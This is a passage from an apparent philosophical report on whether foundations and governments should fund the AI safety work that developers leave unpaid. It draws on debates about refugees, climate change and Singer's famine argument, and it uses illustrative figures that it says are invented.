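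The philosopher Matthias Hoesch proposes, as a compromise, that a state that has done its fair share must still protect the refugees who reach its border but may try to stop more from coming. Stemplowska compares this to a lake with ten zones, each with its own rescuer, where one rescuer saves one person and then fences off his zone, knowing that the other nine won't save anyone. She finds this plainly unacceptable. A foundation would be doing something similar if it paid its share and then stopped accepting applications so that it wouldn't hear about urgent projects.

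### What donors would owe, and where it stops

If donors must take up the slack, they need to know how much of it. The obvious method is to divide the work again each time someone defaults. If governments and donors still split the cost three to one, the developers' default raises the donors' bill from $0.5 billion to $2 billion. The same method applies when donors default, and the table shows what would happen to ten equally rich foundations if they defaulted one after another.

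| Who has defaulted so far | Donors owe in total | Each paying foundation owes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.5 billion | $50 million |
| Developers, who pay $2 billion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Governments too, which pay only $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $650 million |
| Eight of the ten foundations too, which pay nothing | $6.5 billion | $3.25 billion |

The last two foundations owe 65 times their original share. That multiple depends partly on the three-to-one ratio, which comes from invented figures. Owen suggests comparing how much states can do while putting the same strain on their citizens. If a similar test applied here, governments would probably owe far more than three-quarters of the remainder, since they have much more money than foundations.

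Everyone who thinks that people must take up the slack agrees that the duty ends when the burden becomes unreasonable, but few say when that is. Stemplowska and Finley both leave it open. *The limits of nonideal duties* criticizes them for this, since Murphy at least explains how much people must do.

In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018), Cullity examines the limit on how much we must give, starting from the premise that it is wrong not to help a very needy person at insignificant cost. But the opportunities to help never run out. A foundation with $10 billion would hardly notice a grant of $1 million, or the next one, or the one after that. If it may refuse only when a single grant costs too much, it must go on giving until it has almost nothing left. A review of Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* calls the result the "Extreme Demand". People must keep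 giving to aid agencies until the agencies have no more lives to save, or until paying their share of the cost of saving one more life would be a large enough sacrifice to excuse them from saving someone directly.

Cullity ultimately rejects the Extreme Demand. He argues that part of the reason for saving people's lives is that they can then have friendships and projects of their own, so it would be strange if it were wrong for their rescuers to have these things too. Finley's simpler condition limits the *total* sacrifice that a rescuer can reasonably be required to make, so earlier sacrifices count toward the limit.

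Neither limit fits a foundation well, because it has no friendships to protect and its money is already meant for other people. When it gives another $100 million to AI safety, the people it would otherwise have helped lose out. If those people are also in dire need, as malaria patients are, Stemplowska's reason for taking up the developers' slack is also a reason not to divert money from them. The limit for a foundation therefore depends mostly on how urgent its other causes are.

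Suppose donors could reasonably be asked for up to $3 billion if a flood had caused the shortage. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, compares three views of what they would owe if a default caused it instead. On Fair Shares, they would owe $0.5 billion. He thinks this can amount to callous disregard for people in dire need. On Slack-Taking, they would still owe $3 billion, because unfairness makes no difference to what they must do. Bajaj defends a third view, Weighing, on which donors weigh the unfairness of doing more against the value of the help. They might then owe $2 billion, because the last $1 billion would do too little good to justify such an unfair burden. Horton had already suggested something similar.

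Stemplowska rejects Weighing when people are in dire need. She argues that unfairness alone can't make an otherwise reasonable burden unreasonable. Finley agrees, and thinks unfairness should affect only what defaulters owe the people who did their work.

Slack-Taking and Weighing agree when the sacrifice is small, as it usually is at the pond. On both views the rescuer must save the second child, while under Fair Shares the rescuer could stop at one. Weighing has an advantage in the AI case because developers may default every year. A rescuer who does extra work once loses an afternoon, but a foundation could end up covering a company's safety costs for ten years. It seems reasonable for that unfairness to count for something, but it shouldn't count for much when a default leaves an urgent test undone, since the people at risk haven't treated anyone unfairly.

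### A reason to default first

Cohen worries that a duty to take up the slack would tempt people to leave some slack for others. Finley replies that defaulters still do wrong, so the duty gives nobody a moral excuse, but he has no answer if the worry is only about psychology. Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, makes the worry more precise by comparing the duty to a game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve.

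In the same way, a party that makes itself unable to pay forces the others to pay its share. A developer could sign contracts that commit its cash to computing power for years, then truthfully say that it has little left for safety. Nothing suggests that any developer has signed contracts to avoid funding safety. If several parties did this, there may be too few left who can cover the gap.

Chahboun concludes that a duty to take up the slack is workable in fewer situations than its defenders assume, and that it may not be an enforceable duty of justice, since duties of justice depend on people doing their part for one another. This is one of the better arguments on the fair-share side, but it concerns what to announce in advance. It doesn't justify a passer-by leaving drivers in the wreckage after they have crashed.

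### From a drowning child to a small probability

At the pond, the adult knows that the child will drown without help and can see when the child is safe. A donor to AI safety does not know whether a disaster will happen without the gift, and cannot see when people are safe. Suppose that a gift of $100 million would lower the chance of a disaster killing a million people by one in 10,000. On average, the gift would save 100 lives, at $1 million each. That is cheap by the standards of American agencies, which value a life at about $10 million. But the gift would have a 99.99% chance of making no difference to whether the disaster happens.

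The benefit to each person also looks tiny. Spread across eight billion people, the gift would lower each person's chance of dying by about one in 80 million. Nobody is in dire need of that, so someone who considers people one at a time, as Cullity does in the pond case, might conclude that there is no duty to rescue anyone.

Owen's example of a swimming spot suggests that this doesn't follow. On a quiet afternoon a lifeguard rescues nobody, and no particular child stands to gain much from having one there. The neighbours should still have a lifeguard, because they can be fairly sure that without one some child will eventually drown. The argument is weaker for AI, because the disaster may never happen. But a neighbourhood would have to act even if there were only a one in five chance of many children drowning, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe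 from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at about that level. The duty is much weaker if the risk is one in a million, or if nobody can tell whether the proposed work would reduce it.

Uncertainty also affects what counts as doing enough. Stemplowska interprets Owen's demand for effectiveness as requiring reasonable steps to succeed. Donors who fund a well-designed project that turns out to be useless have therefore done their duty, but donors who never check whether their projects work may not have.

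Sometimes others can't take up the slack without the developer's cooperation. Finley describes a poisoned man whose antidote has two ingredients. Smith has one and Jones has the other. Smith refuses to give up his because he likes its colour. Jones offers hers and pleads with Smith, but the man dies. Jones isn't to blame. Donors who have paid for a team of outside testers are like Jones if a company won't let the team examine its model. They have to press the company to cooperate and be ready to help if it does, but they don't have to spend more money on tests that can't take place.

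Donors are in danger themselves, unlike the adults on the bank, but this gives them almost no self-interested reason to give. At $10 million a life, a donor who pays $100 million to reduce the risk by one in 80 million gets a personal benefit worth about 12 cents.

Finley mentions a proposal by the philosopher Michael Ridge that rescuers and the people they rescue should share the burden that defaulters leave. Finley rejects it because the people being rescued never had a share of the rescue. With AI, most adults at risk do have a share, because they pay taxes to governments that ought to fund safety. If governments pay for the slack out of general taxation, they spread the cost among rescuers and rescued, much as Ridge proposed. Finley's objection would still apply to children and to people in countries too poor to pay.

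### Can someone who has defaulted force others to pay?

Unlike Miller, Stemplowska thinks that others may always enforce the duty to take up the slack when people are in dire need. She imagines two states, Fair and Slacker. Fair has taken in its share of refugees, while Slacker has taken in few or none. Slacker won't take more, but it could force Fair to take the refugees whom Slacker should have accepted.

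It would be outrageous for Slacker to do this, since it could admit the refugees itself. Stemplowska agrees that Slacker has no right to do it and wrongs Fair by doing it. But she argues that if these are the only two ways to protect the refugees, Slacker may use force on their behalf, and Fair must not resist, because resisting would leave them without protection. She compares this to a car owner who could stop a thief only by killing him. The owner has to let the thief drive away, but the thief has still wronged the owner. Fair could afterwards claim compensation from Slacker for both the extra work and the coercion.

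Owen and Hoesch both think that a state which has done its share may resist such coercion by international institutions. Hoesch's reason is that nobody may force others to do more than they do themselves. Stemplowska notes that, because international bodies consist largely of states that do too little, his rule would stop them from making any state do even its fair share. Applied to AI, the rule might stop governments that have barely begun to fund safety from making developers pay for it. Governments could reply that they are using their power to stop companies from endangering people, which is different from the power to demand help.

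Owen would also set lower penalties for states that refuse to do extra than for states that refuse to do their share. Stemplowska doubts even this. If ten states each leave 10,000 refugees in danger, and one state that has done its share could protect all 100,000, she thinks heavier pressure on that one state might be justified.

Suppose a government has paid none of its own $1.5 billion and puts a levy on foundations to fund safety testing. If Stemplowska is right, the foundations have a serious complaint, but they may not avoid the levy by moving their money abroad if people in dire need would then lose protection. Her argument assumes, however, that there is no other way to protect people, and a government that can tax the developers in its own country has one. Owen argues that coercing those who have done their share wrongs them if the same coercion could have made the defaulters do more.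 By that test, the government should tax the developers first.

A small country whose people face risks from a foreign company's models may not have that choice. It can't tax the company or inspect its models, but it can tax its own citizens and foundations to pay for defences. If the country has never spent anything on safety itself, it is in Slacker's position. Stemplowska would let it impose the tax but expect it to apologise and pay the foundations back.

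## What does the climate debate say about stepping in for polluters?

A small country that pays to protect itself against foreign AI models is in a similar position to low-lying island states facing climate change. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in one atmosphere, so a country that cuts its own emissions still suffers if others don't cut theirs. Philosophers have debated whether willing countries should cut more than their fair share to make up for the rest. Their arguments are the closest published precedent for donors deciding whether to fund the safety work that AI developers don't. None of these philosophers wrote about AI, so the comparisons with AI are this report's own.

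### Less than a share, a share, or more

In 2012 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that, even if countries did what they had promised, global emissions in 2020 would be 8 to 13 billion tonnes too high for a good chance of keeping global warming below 2°C. (UNEP converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) UNEP calls this excess the emissions gap. In *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) asks whether countries able to help close it should contribute less than their fair share, exactly their fair share, or more.

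Australia promised to cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020, by up to 15% if other countries accepted substantial limits, and by 25% if they agreed on an ambitious global deal. Schwenkenbecher thinks 5% was far below Australia's fair share. She cites Henry Shue's remark that refusing to do more than your share until others do theirs is very different from refusing to do even your own share. A developer that will pay its share of safety costs only when its rivals pay theirs is behaving like Australia. The fair-share view doesn't excuse this, because it protects only those who have done their share from having to do more.

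Schwenkenbecher argues that capable countries should do more than their share, either by cutting their own emissions further or by helping other countries cut theirs. Her case is stronger because leaving the shortfall would be unjust and the failure would very likely be irreversible. It would be unjust because the people whom warming hurts most are poor or not yet born and did least to cause it. If the failure is irreversible, willing countries can't get the defaulters to put things right later, so they must choose between doing the missing work themselves and leaving it undone.

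This distinction could help donors decide which part of the developers' slack to take up. A developer that neglects research into how its models reason can start next year, and donors have time to press it to do so. But if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) without checking whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, nobody can take the model back. Donors therefore have a much stronger reason to pay for that check than for the research. The difference shrinks if very dangerous systems are only a year or two away, because research that starts next year may then finish too late.

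### Is it unfair to the willing?

Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, also think that willing countries have a reason to make extra cuts to compensate for the others, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. They call this reason *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it. They then answer the objections that extra cuts are unfair to the countries making them and that such cuts don't work.

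The complaint that doing extra is unfair often rests on a comparison with the defaulters. A country that does extra pays for its own share and then for part of theirs. Schwenkenbecher, like Hohl and Roser, rejects this complaint because a country that does only its fair share is also worse off than a defaulter, so the same complaint would excuse everyone from doing anything as soon as one country defaulted.

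A better complaint is that willing countries bear costs they would have avoided if everyone had done their duty. Hohl and Roser accept that this is unfair but don't think the unfairness is decisive when others are defaulting. Schwenkenbecher argues that fairness can give way when the danger is imminent and the loss irreversible, as long as the unfairness to the willing countries is no greater than the unfairness to the victims.

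She thinks this is probably true for most capable countries. One plan to make Australia's energy supply (apart from transport) carbon-free would have cost about 3% of GDP for ten years. The economist Nicholas Stern estimated that climate change would cost the world at least 5% of its GDP every year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Some of the extra burden is also only a matter of timing, because every country has to bring its emissions close to zero eventually, and one that takes up the slack gets there sooner. Later it could cut more slowly, pay less towards adapting to a warmer world, or claim compensation from the defaulters.

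Donors to AI safety have no such endpoint. A foundation that pays for extra testing this year isn't just paying early for something it would have had to fund later. If developers keep defaulting, it will face the same request next year. It could get something like the countries' relief by spending several years' money early, but only if a government or a developer then takes over the work.

In *Climate Justice*, the philosopher Sabine Hohl raises a more basic doubt about the fairness objection. Hohl notes that people usually apply this objection to duties of beneficence, while a country that cuts its emissions is refraining from harming people or violating their rights. At first sight, this seems to help the fair-share side, since a driver's duty to brake at a crossing doesn't grow because other drivers speed.

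Emissions differ from driving, however, because the harm depends on the total. The atmosphere can take only so much more carbon before warming passes 2°C. If other countries emit more than their share, a tonne that would otherwise have been harmless does damage, so a country may have to emit less just to avoid doing harm. The same could be true of AI developers. Releasing a model that is good at finding security flaws may be fairly safe if rivals' models can't exploit those flaws, but reckless if they can. But this argument does not apply to ordinary donors, because they build no models that could become harmful when developers fail to fund safety.

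### When refusing to cooperate is justified

Schwenkenbecher accepts that a party may sometimes rightly do less than its share. It might withdraw to punish defaulters so that everyone cooperates on fair terms later. This works only if the others can see that the withdrawal is a punishment and want the common good more than they want to keep defaulting.

She expects refusals over climate to have the opposite effect. The European Union, Japan, New Zealand and Norway had all promised larger cuts if others made them too. A country that cut its emissions sharply would bring those promises closer to taking effect, while one that refused would give everybody else a reason to wait.

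Donors could try the same tactic on developers. Suppose several foundations pay for a nonprofit that tests every developer's models for free. The foundations could announce that they will stop funding the tests unless developers pay half the cost. Developers will probably pay if they find the tests useful. Otherwise, the tests will stop and the public will be less safe. The threat therefore works best for safety work that developers already want, where donors are least needed.

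Refusing is also justified when contributing would be pointless. Schwenkenbecher imagines a heavy armoire that takes four people to lift, with only three people present. The three have no duty to lift their corners, since the armoire won't move. If someone is trapped under it, the three must still try to help in some other way, for example by fetching a fourth person.

Emissions cuts have no such threshold. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the present rate add around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. On those figures, a country that avoids emitting one billion tonnes lowers the peak by roughly 0.0005°C, whatever other countries do, which is a very small benefit to each of billions of people.

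### How the gap has moved since 2013

Schwenkenbecher's reply to Liam Murphy depends on the emissions gap being an emergency. She thinks fairness should matter a great deal in permanent arrangements, and that Murphy's limit on sacrifice makes most sense there. But she saw the years before 2020 as a shrinking opportunity to act, during which fairness could wait. Those years have passed, and UNEP still reports a gap.

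| UNEP report | Year the gap is for | Gap to a 2°C path, billion tonnes | Gap to a 1.5°C path, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2020 | 8–13 | – |
| 2025 | 2035 | 12 | 23 |
| 2026 | 2035 | 6 | 16 |

The 2025 figures come from Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025), and the 2026 figures from UNEP's October summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap looks much smaller in 2026 largely because UNEP changed the paths it measures emissions against. The new paths start from actual emissions in 2025 and allow for the failure to cut them earlier. Measured against the 1.5°C path from the 2025 report, the 2026 gap would have been 25 billion tonnes instead of 16, slightly larger than the year before.

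The new 1.5°C path lets warming reach 1.7 or 1.8°C around mid-century before bringing it back down by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), this path would require a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. Countries' current pledges would achieve 11 to 15% even if every country kept them, and not every country will. The year before, UNEP found that only seven members of the G20 group of large economies were likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and that nine were likely to miss them, as Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports. Over the past decade, 63 countries together cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

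Schwenkenbecher was right that the effects of delay can be irreversible. UNEP now says the world has lost its chance to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. But she was too pessimistic about 2°C, which she expected would probably be out of reach if the world waited until after 2020. UNEP still describes a path with a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C if countries start making deep emissions cuts at once.

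Her reply to Murphy becomes weaker the longer the gap lasts. An emergency that lasts more than a decade looks like one of the persistent problems in which she thinks fairness matters a great deal. She also said that fairness should be restored in the long run, but the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. Without agreed shares, a country that did extra would find it hard to prove how much others owe it.

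AI donors who pay for a neglected test because it is urgent this year could end up in the same position unless they agree in advance when their funding ends and who takes over.

### Carbon leakage

The objection that extra cuts don't work rests mostly on *carbon leakage*, which happens when cuts in one place cause emissions to rise elsewhere. If a country taxes carbon, its steel becomes more expensive, and some customers buy from countries without a tax, where mills burn more coal as a result. The country also buys less fuel, which lowers the world price, so other countries buy more.

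Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 3 million as a result. The leakage rate is 30%, and global emissions fall by 7 million tonnes. At that rate, the country would have to cut about 14.3 million tonnes to reduce global emissions by 10 million. Leakage makes the cut pointless only if it reaches 100%. Below that, it raises the cost of each tonne of global reduction, so a willing country sooner reaches the limit of what anyone can reasonably ask of it. It also adds to the unfairness, because the defaulters get cheaper fuel and more customers.

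Hohl and Roser reply that nobody has made the empirical case that extra cuts are ineffective. Even if someone did, they say, willing countries could take up the slack "in other forms." This second answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on any leakage rate. A country whose cuts are largely offset by leakage could, for instance, help poorer countries cut their emissions or pay for their sea defences.

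Countries can also reduce leakage. In *Grenzausgleichsmechanismen*, a set of German lecture slides on climate policy, Becker (2015) discusses border charges that make importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, so that foreign steelmakers lose their advantage. Leakage can even be negative. Schwenkenbecher points out that technically advanced countries can develop clean technology that makes cuts easier for everyone, and Becker mentions the hope that pioneers will reduce other countries' uncertainty about what climate policy costs.

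The benefits of an AI developer's precautions can leak in much the same way, because a rival that wins customers from a more careful company has more money to train its next model. A government could require the same tests for every model sold in the country, wherever the developer is based, which would work something like a border charge.

Donors' money can leak too. Suppose a foundation pays a nonprofit to hire ten safety researchers, and four of them leave safety teams at developers that don't replace them. The field gains only six researchers, a leakage rate of 40%. Developers might also cut their own safety budgets in response to gifts, which would be a more direct kind of leakage. As in climate, leakage is a reason to choose grants carefully, but it would justify giving nothing only if almost all the money leaked.

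### Caney's six responses to default

Doing the defaulters' work is only one of six responses that Caney (2016) identifies in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*. He starts from the idea that a fair division of duties gives everyone the protection they are owed and asks nobody to do more than that requires. So if some people default, either the victims get less protection or somebody else takes on more of the burden.

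One option is to lower the target. Countries could give up on keeping warming well below 2°C and choose an easier goal. UNEP partly did this when it moved to a 1.5°C path with overshoot, although the old path was no longer possible. A month earlier, Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised a separate UNEP report on overshoot for barely mentioning an end to fossil fuels. In AI, governments and donors might settle for testing only the few most capable models. Lower targets can also make defaulters look better. If the world decided it needed only $6 billion of safety work a year instead of $10 billion, the developers' 80% share would fall to $4.8 billion, and their shortfall from $6 billion to $2.8 billion, without their paying any more.

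Another response to polluters who don't do their share is to reassign their responsibilities to others, as Schwenkenbecher proposes. Willing countries would cut their emissions further. In AI, governments and donors would pay for the safety tests that developers skip.

Caney calls the next two kinds "burden-shifting." The first puts the burden on innocent third parties. Hydroelectric dams can displace indigenous peoples, and energy taxes can leave poor households unable to heat their homes. People should normally avoid policies with such effects, but might accept them if the alternative is no climate policy at all. Similarly, if developers won't stop their models from helping people make dangerous viruses, a government might require DNA synthesis companies to check every customer. This would slow down medical researchers and raise their costs, though they have done nothing wrong.

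The second kind of burden-shifting lets victims impose burdens on defaulters that it would normally be wrong to impose. Caney gives no example, but people whose island has disappeared under the sea might settle in a high-emitting country without its permission. In AI, researchers might break a company's terms of use to test a model that the company won't let outsiders examine. A developer that pays its share would have good reason to complain about this, but one that neglects testing has less.

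People can also compromise on ideals other than justice. Caney's example is building a dam that floods a place of great natural value. In AI, the compromised ideal could be scientific openness. Scientists normally publish the evidence for their conclusions, but METR published its assessment of Anthropic despite the company's redactions. Accepting such terms may be better than having no outside assessment.

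The last response is to change incentives so that fewer people default in future. Caney notes that governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewable energy, and that campaigners could press them to stop. He also likes the philosopher Thomas Pogge's proposal for a fund that would pay companies according to how much clean technology they develop and share. A similar fund for AI could pay developers according to how many rivals adopt their safety methods. Caney suggests campaigners publish league tables of countries' climate efforts, and donors could pay for similar tables of AI developers. If a table costing $5 million a year shamed developers into paying 1% of their missing $6 billion, it would raise $60 million.

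Caney thinks the right response differs from person to person. People who have more than their fair share of the world's goods should act first, so a rich American may have to cut emissions further when others don't do their share, but a villager in Bangladesh doesn't. People also have different opportunities to help. Lawyers can bring climate cases, for example, and students can press their universities to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. For AI, this means an engineer at a developer might do most by arguing for a larger safety budget, while a foundation might do most by paying for safety work the developer will never fund.

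Caney also insists that people weigh climate together with poverty, health and other issues, since a carbon tax on imports can ruin African farmers. A foundation would likewise have to weigh AI safety against malaria. This is sensible, but it makes Caney's account hard to use as a limit on what a foundation must do. The account helps a foundation compare its options, but how much is enough depends on the theory of justice the foundation accepts. Caney's own theory is egalitarian, so under it the rich would owe a lot.

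### Most safety donors build no AI

The countries willing to step in for others in the climate debate are nearly all polluters themselves. When Germany cuts more than its fair share of emissions, it is reducing harm that Germans do. Bourban's *Mitigation Duties* assigns duties to cut emissions to individuals, states, cities and other local authorities, international bodies, and companies, all of which emit greenhouse gases or influence those who do. A foundation whose money came from retail has no comparable connection to AI risk. Schwenkenbecher's and Hohl's arguments from the duty not to harm therefore don't apply to it, and only the argument from people's need for help remains.

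A careful developer among careless ones is the closest match to a willing country. It also adds to the danger, knows the technology, and can share its safety methods with its rivals. If Schwenkenbecher is right about Germany, such a developer should do more than its fair share when others fail to do theirs, within what it can afford. Donors with AI fortunes fall somewhere between the careful developer and the retail foundation.

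### A handful of developers, nearly two hundred states

Caney counts 197 parties to the UN climate convention, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models. The smaller number should make it easier to agree on shares and to see who is defaulting or breaking the agreement. A threat to stop cooperating is also more credible, because each company can watch how the others respond.

The contrast with AI is less sharp than the numbers suggest. The G20 members, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of the world's emissions, so a climate deal among about twenty governments would cover most of the problem. Having few parties also makes each default more serious. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will cancel about 0.1°C of progress. That is a serious loss, but one country's default does not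 cause the whole disaster, whereas a single AI developer's default might.

### A tonne is a tonne, but a test is not a decision

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Texas affects the atmosphere in the same way as a tonne from Norway, so people can pay to offset their emissions. Bourban reports a calculation by the philosopher William MacAskill that the average American could cancel all of their emissions for $105 a year by giving to Cool Earth, a charity that protects rainforests. Bourban cautions that carbon stored in this way can escape again. In principle, though, willing countries can make up for the defaulters' emissions tonne for tonne.

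Donors can't do this with much of AI safety. They can pay for research, but they can't decide for a company whether to release its model. Suppose developers fail to contribute $6 billion. Of that, $2 billion would have paid for research and public defences that anyone could carry out, $2.5 billion for tests that require access to unreleased models, and $1.5 billion for precautions that only the developer can take, such as securing its own computers. Donors can cover the first $2 billion by themselves. The $2.5 billion of tests is like the armoire, since donors' money achieves nothing there unless the developers give access. Donors can't take up the last $1.5 billion of slack, however much they spend. So if governments refuse to pay more, donors can usefully spend at most $5 billion, including their own $0.5 billion share, even if they are willing to pay the full $6.5 billion.

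The risks don't add up like emissions either. For example, four careful developers might each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one careless developer a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.5%. Even if donors made all four careful developers perfectly safe, the chance would still be 10%, whereas getting the careless one to halve its risk would lower it to 8.7%. With emissions, a very large cut by the willing can always make up for a smaller failure by someone else.

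Safety work has one advantage over cutting emissions, because every developer can use the same published safety method. A country that cuts a tonne of emissions has removed only that tonne, while donors who pay for a safety method may reduce several companies' risks at once, as long as the companies adopt it.

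## Should a donor deciding on the next dollar ignore who is to blame?

Who caused the shortfall usually matters to some degree in arguments about stepping in for others, whether the case is a drowning child or climate change. A foundation could ignore that question and ask only where its next dollar will do the most good. It would then treat the $6 billion that developers haven't paid as it would treat a need created by a flood or a bad harvest. Peter Singer gave the classic argument for this approach, and people who raise money for AI safety often reason the same way.

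### Singer's £5

In late 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. Singer reported that keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million and that the world had given £65 million. About 93 million donors giving £5 each could have covered the full amount. Singer imagined a donor who reasons that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough. The donor also assumes that nobody has to give more than others in the same position, and concludes that £5 is all anyone owes.

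Singer accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. The first premise assumes that everyone gives, so the argument shows only that a donor would owe £5 if everyone else gave £5. Not everyone does, and a donor who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering than one who stops there.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. In the invented example, donors would owe $0.5 billion if developers paid $8 billion, but developers pay $2 billion. Liam Murphy doesn't make this mistake, because he explicitly uses an imagined world of full compliance to limit what people owe in the real one. Singer's reply therefore defeats the casual argument for stopping at a fair share, but not a principle like Murphy's.

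Singer also denies that the number of possible helpers matters. Someone who sees a child drowning may feel less guilty about not helping if nobody else is helping either, but Singer thinks it absurd to say that this lessens the duty to help.

Other people's gifts matter to Singer because they change how much is still needed. One objection to his view is that if everyone gave until another pound would hurt them as much as it helped a refugee, the relief fund would end up with far more than it could use. Singer replies that this could happen only if people gave at about the same time without expecting each other's gifts. Otherwise, later donors can see what is still needed and owe no more than that. If ten foundations each send $10 million to fill the same $10 million gap, they waste $90 million, which they could easily avoid by talking to each other first.

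### The tree and the people who walked away

Kugelberg and Stemplowska call this approach the "makes-no-difference view". On this view, the tenth adult at the pond has the same duty whether the other nine walked off or a fallen tree blocked their way.

Consequentialists hold this view because they judge an act by its results. Once the other nine are gone, the least burdensome way to save everybody changes from ten short swims to one long series of them. The burden on the rescuer may also change which outcome is best. If the tenth adult would probably drown on the eighth trip, it may be best to stop at seven, but the same would be true if the tree had fallen. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside the possibility that people might behave better in future if nobody covered for defaulters, but a consequentialist would have to count it.

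Deontologists think other things matter besides results, and most of them allow people to refuse large sacrifices even when making them would be best. They can still accept the makes-no-difference view, because whether someone may refuse a rescue normally depends on how much they would have to sacrifice and how much the victim would lose, and neither changes with the reason the others didn't help. In *Permissibility in a world of wrongdoing* (2016), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros criticises a halfway view on which people must do more than their fair share after a default, but less than they would have to after an accident.

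Kugelberg and Stemplowska credit Tadros with a case in which ten rabies patients have an equal claim to treatment, whether they were infected by accident or by a criminal. A hospital with only five doses should presumably draw lots among all ten rather than putting the crime victims first or last.

The case is about who gets help, so it doesn't settle who should pay. Someone could agree about the lottery and still insist that the criminal pay for five of the treatments. But the doctor has to decide tonight, and a court can deal with the bill later.

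A person in danger from a careless AI developer has as strong a claim to protection as a person in danger from a natural pandemic. Donors therefore shouldn't give less to AI safety because companies caused the problem, or more because the companies' behaviour makes them angry.

### Counting what others will pay

Singer's essay inspired Toby Ord and William MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, where more than 11,000 people have pledged to give away 10% of their income. Both were early leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where time and money do the most good. Effective altruists often compare problems with a simple formula:

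good done by an extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

*Scale* is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that 1% more spending would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar raises total spending, so it is high when the total is low. A $1 million gift raises spending by 1% in a field that receives $100 million a year, but by only 0.01% in one that receives $10 billion.

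The total here is what people spend or will spend, not what they ought to spend. In the invented example it is $4 billion, and the $10 billion owed in total doesn't enter the formula. When developers don't pay their share, AI safety is more neglected, which strengthens the case for giving.

How much stronger depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as spending rises. A common assumption is that returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each 1% increase in spending does the same amount of good, whatever the current total. When the total is $10 billion, a 1% increase costs $100 million. When it is $4 billion, a 1% increase costs $40 million, so the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good. If total spending of x does k × ln(x) of good, the next dollar does about k/x.

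The advantage shrinks as donors give more. Raising spending from $4 billion to $5 billion does about 2.3 times as much good as raising it from $10 billion to $11 billion, assuming logarithmic returns. If the value of the next dollar instead falls with the square root of total spending, the multiplier is about 1.6, and if it falls with the square, the multiplier is 6.25. The logarithmic assumption fits informal estimates in the field, in which the next dollar loses about half its value each time spending doubles.

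A developer's failure to pay its share can also make a donor's next dollar worth less. A reader commenting on *fair shares and others responsibilities* gives the example of Bob, who needs two doses of a medicine to protect him from a serious disease and will only get sick from one. If the person who owes him the second dose won't give it, the other helper should give him both or neither. Similarly, a donor might pay for tests that find dangerous flaws in a model, but the tests may achieve little if the developer won't pay engineers to fix the flaws. A donor who can pay for both the tests and the fixes should consider it, and one who can't should fund something else.

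For the same reason, the figure of 2.5 holds only if donors can fund all of the work. If $4 billion of the $10 billion would have paid for research and public defences, and $2 billion of that is missing because of the default, the next dollar there is worth twice what it would have been, not 2.5 times. A donor's dollar is worth nothing in work that only a developer can do, however neglected that work is.

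### When malaria wins

A higher value for the next dollar doesn't by itself make AI safety the best place to give. The table compares AI safety with a malaria charity, assuming that another dollar against malaria always does the same amount of good and that returns to AI safety are logarithmic. Developers and governments together pay $3.5 billion in the third column and $9.5 billion in the last. Gifts are annual totals from all donors, in billions of dollars.

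| Value of a safety dollar at full funding (malaria dollar = 1) | Value when total spending is $4 billion | Donors' best gift if developers default | Donors' best gift if developers pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the next safety dollar is worth more than a malaria dollar until total spending reaches $5 billion, where the two are equal. Others pay $3.5 billion, so donors should give $1.5 billion to safety and the rest of their money to fight malaria. In the first row, a malaria dollar is worth more despite the developers' default, so donors should give nothing to AI safety, not even the $0.5 billion that the fair-share view would require. In the last row, they should take up all the slack. The calculation does not depend on whether the developers could have paid.

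Real donors don't know which row they are in. If a gift of $100 million lowers the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000, it costs $1 million per life saved, on average, if the disaster would kill a million people, and $125 if it would kill all eight billion. The best malaria charities save a life for about $5,000, by common estimates, so the gift is 200 times worse than they are in the first case and 40 times better in the second. The developers' failure to fund safety changes the value of a dollar by a factor of two or three, while a different guess about the size of the disaster can change it by a factor of thousands.

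### How people who raise money for AI safety argue

Published appeals for AI safety mostly focus on what additional money would achieve, without offering a philosophical defense of that approach. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal to other donors, for instance, was about how little money there was and what more of it could do. Charles Jones's economic model similarly sets the best level of spending by what the last dollar achieves and leaves open who should pay.

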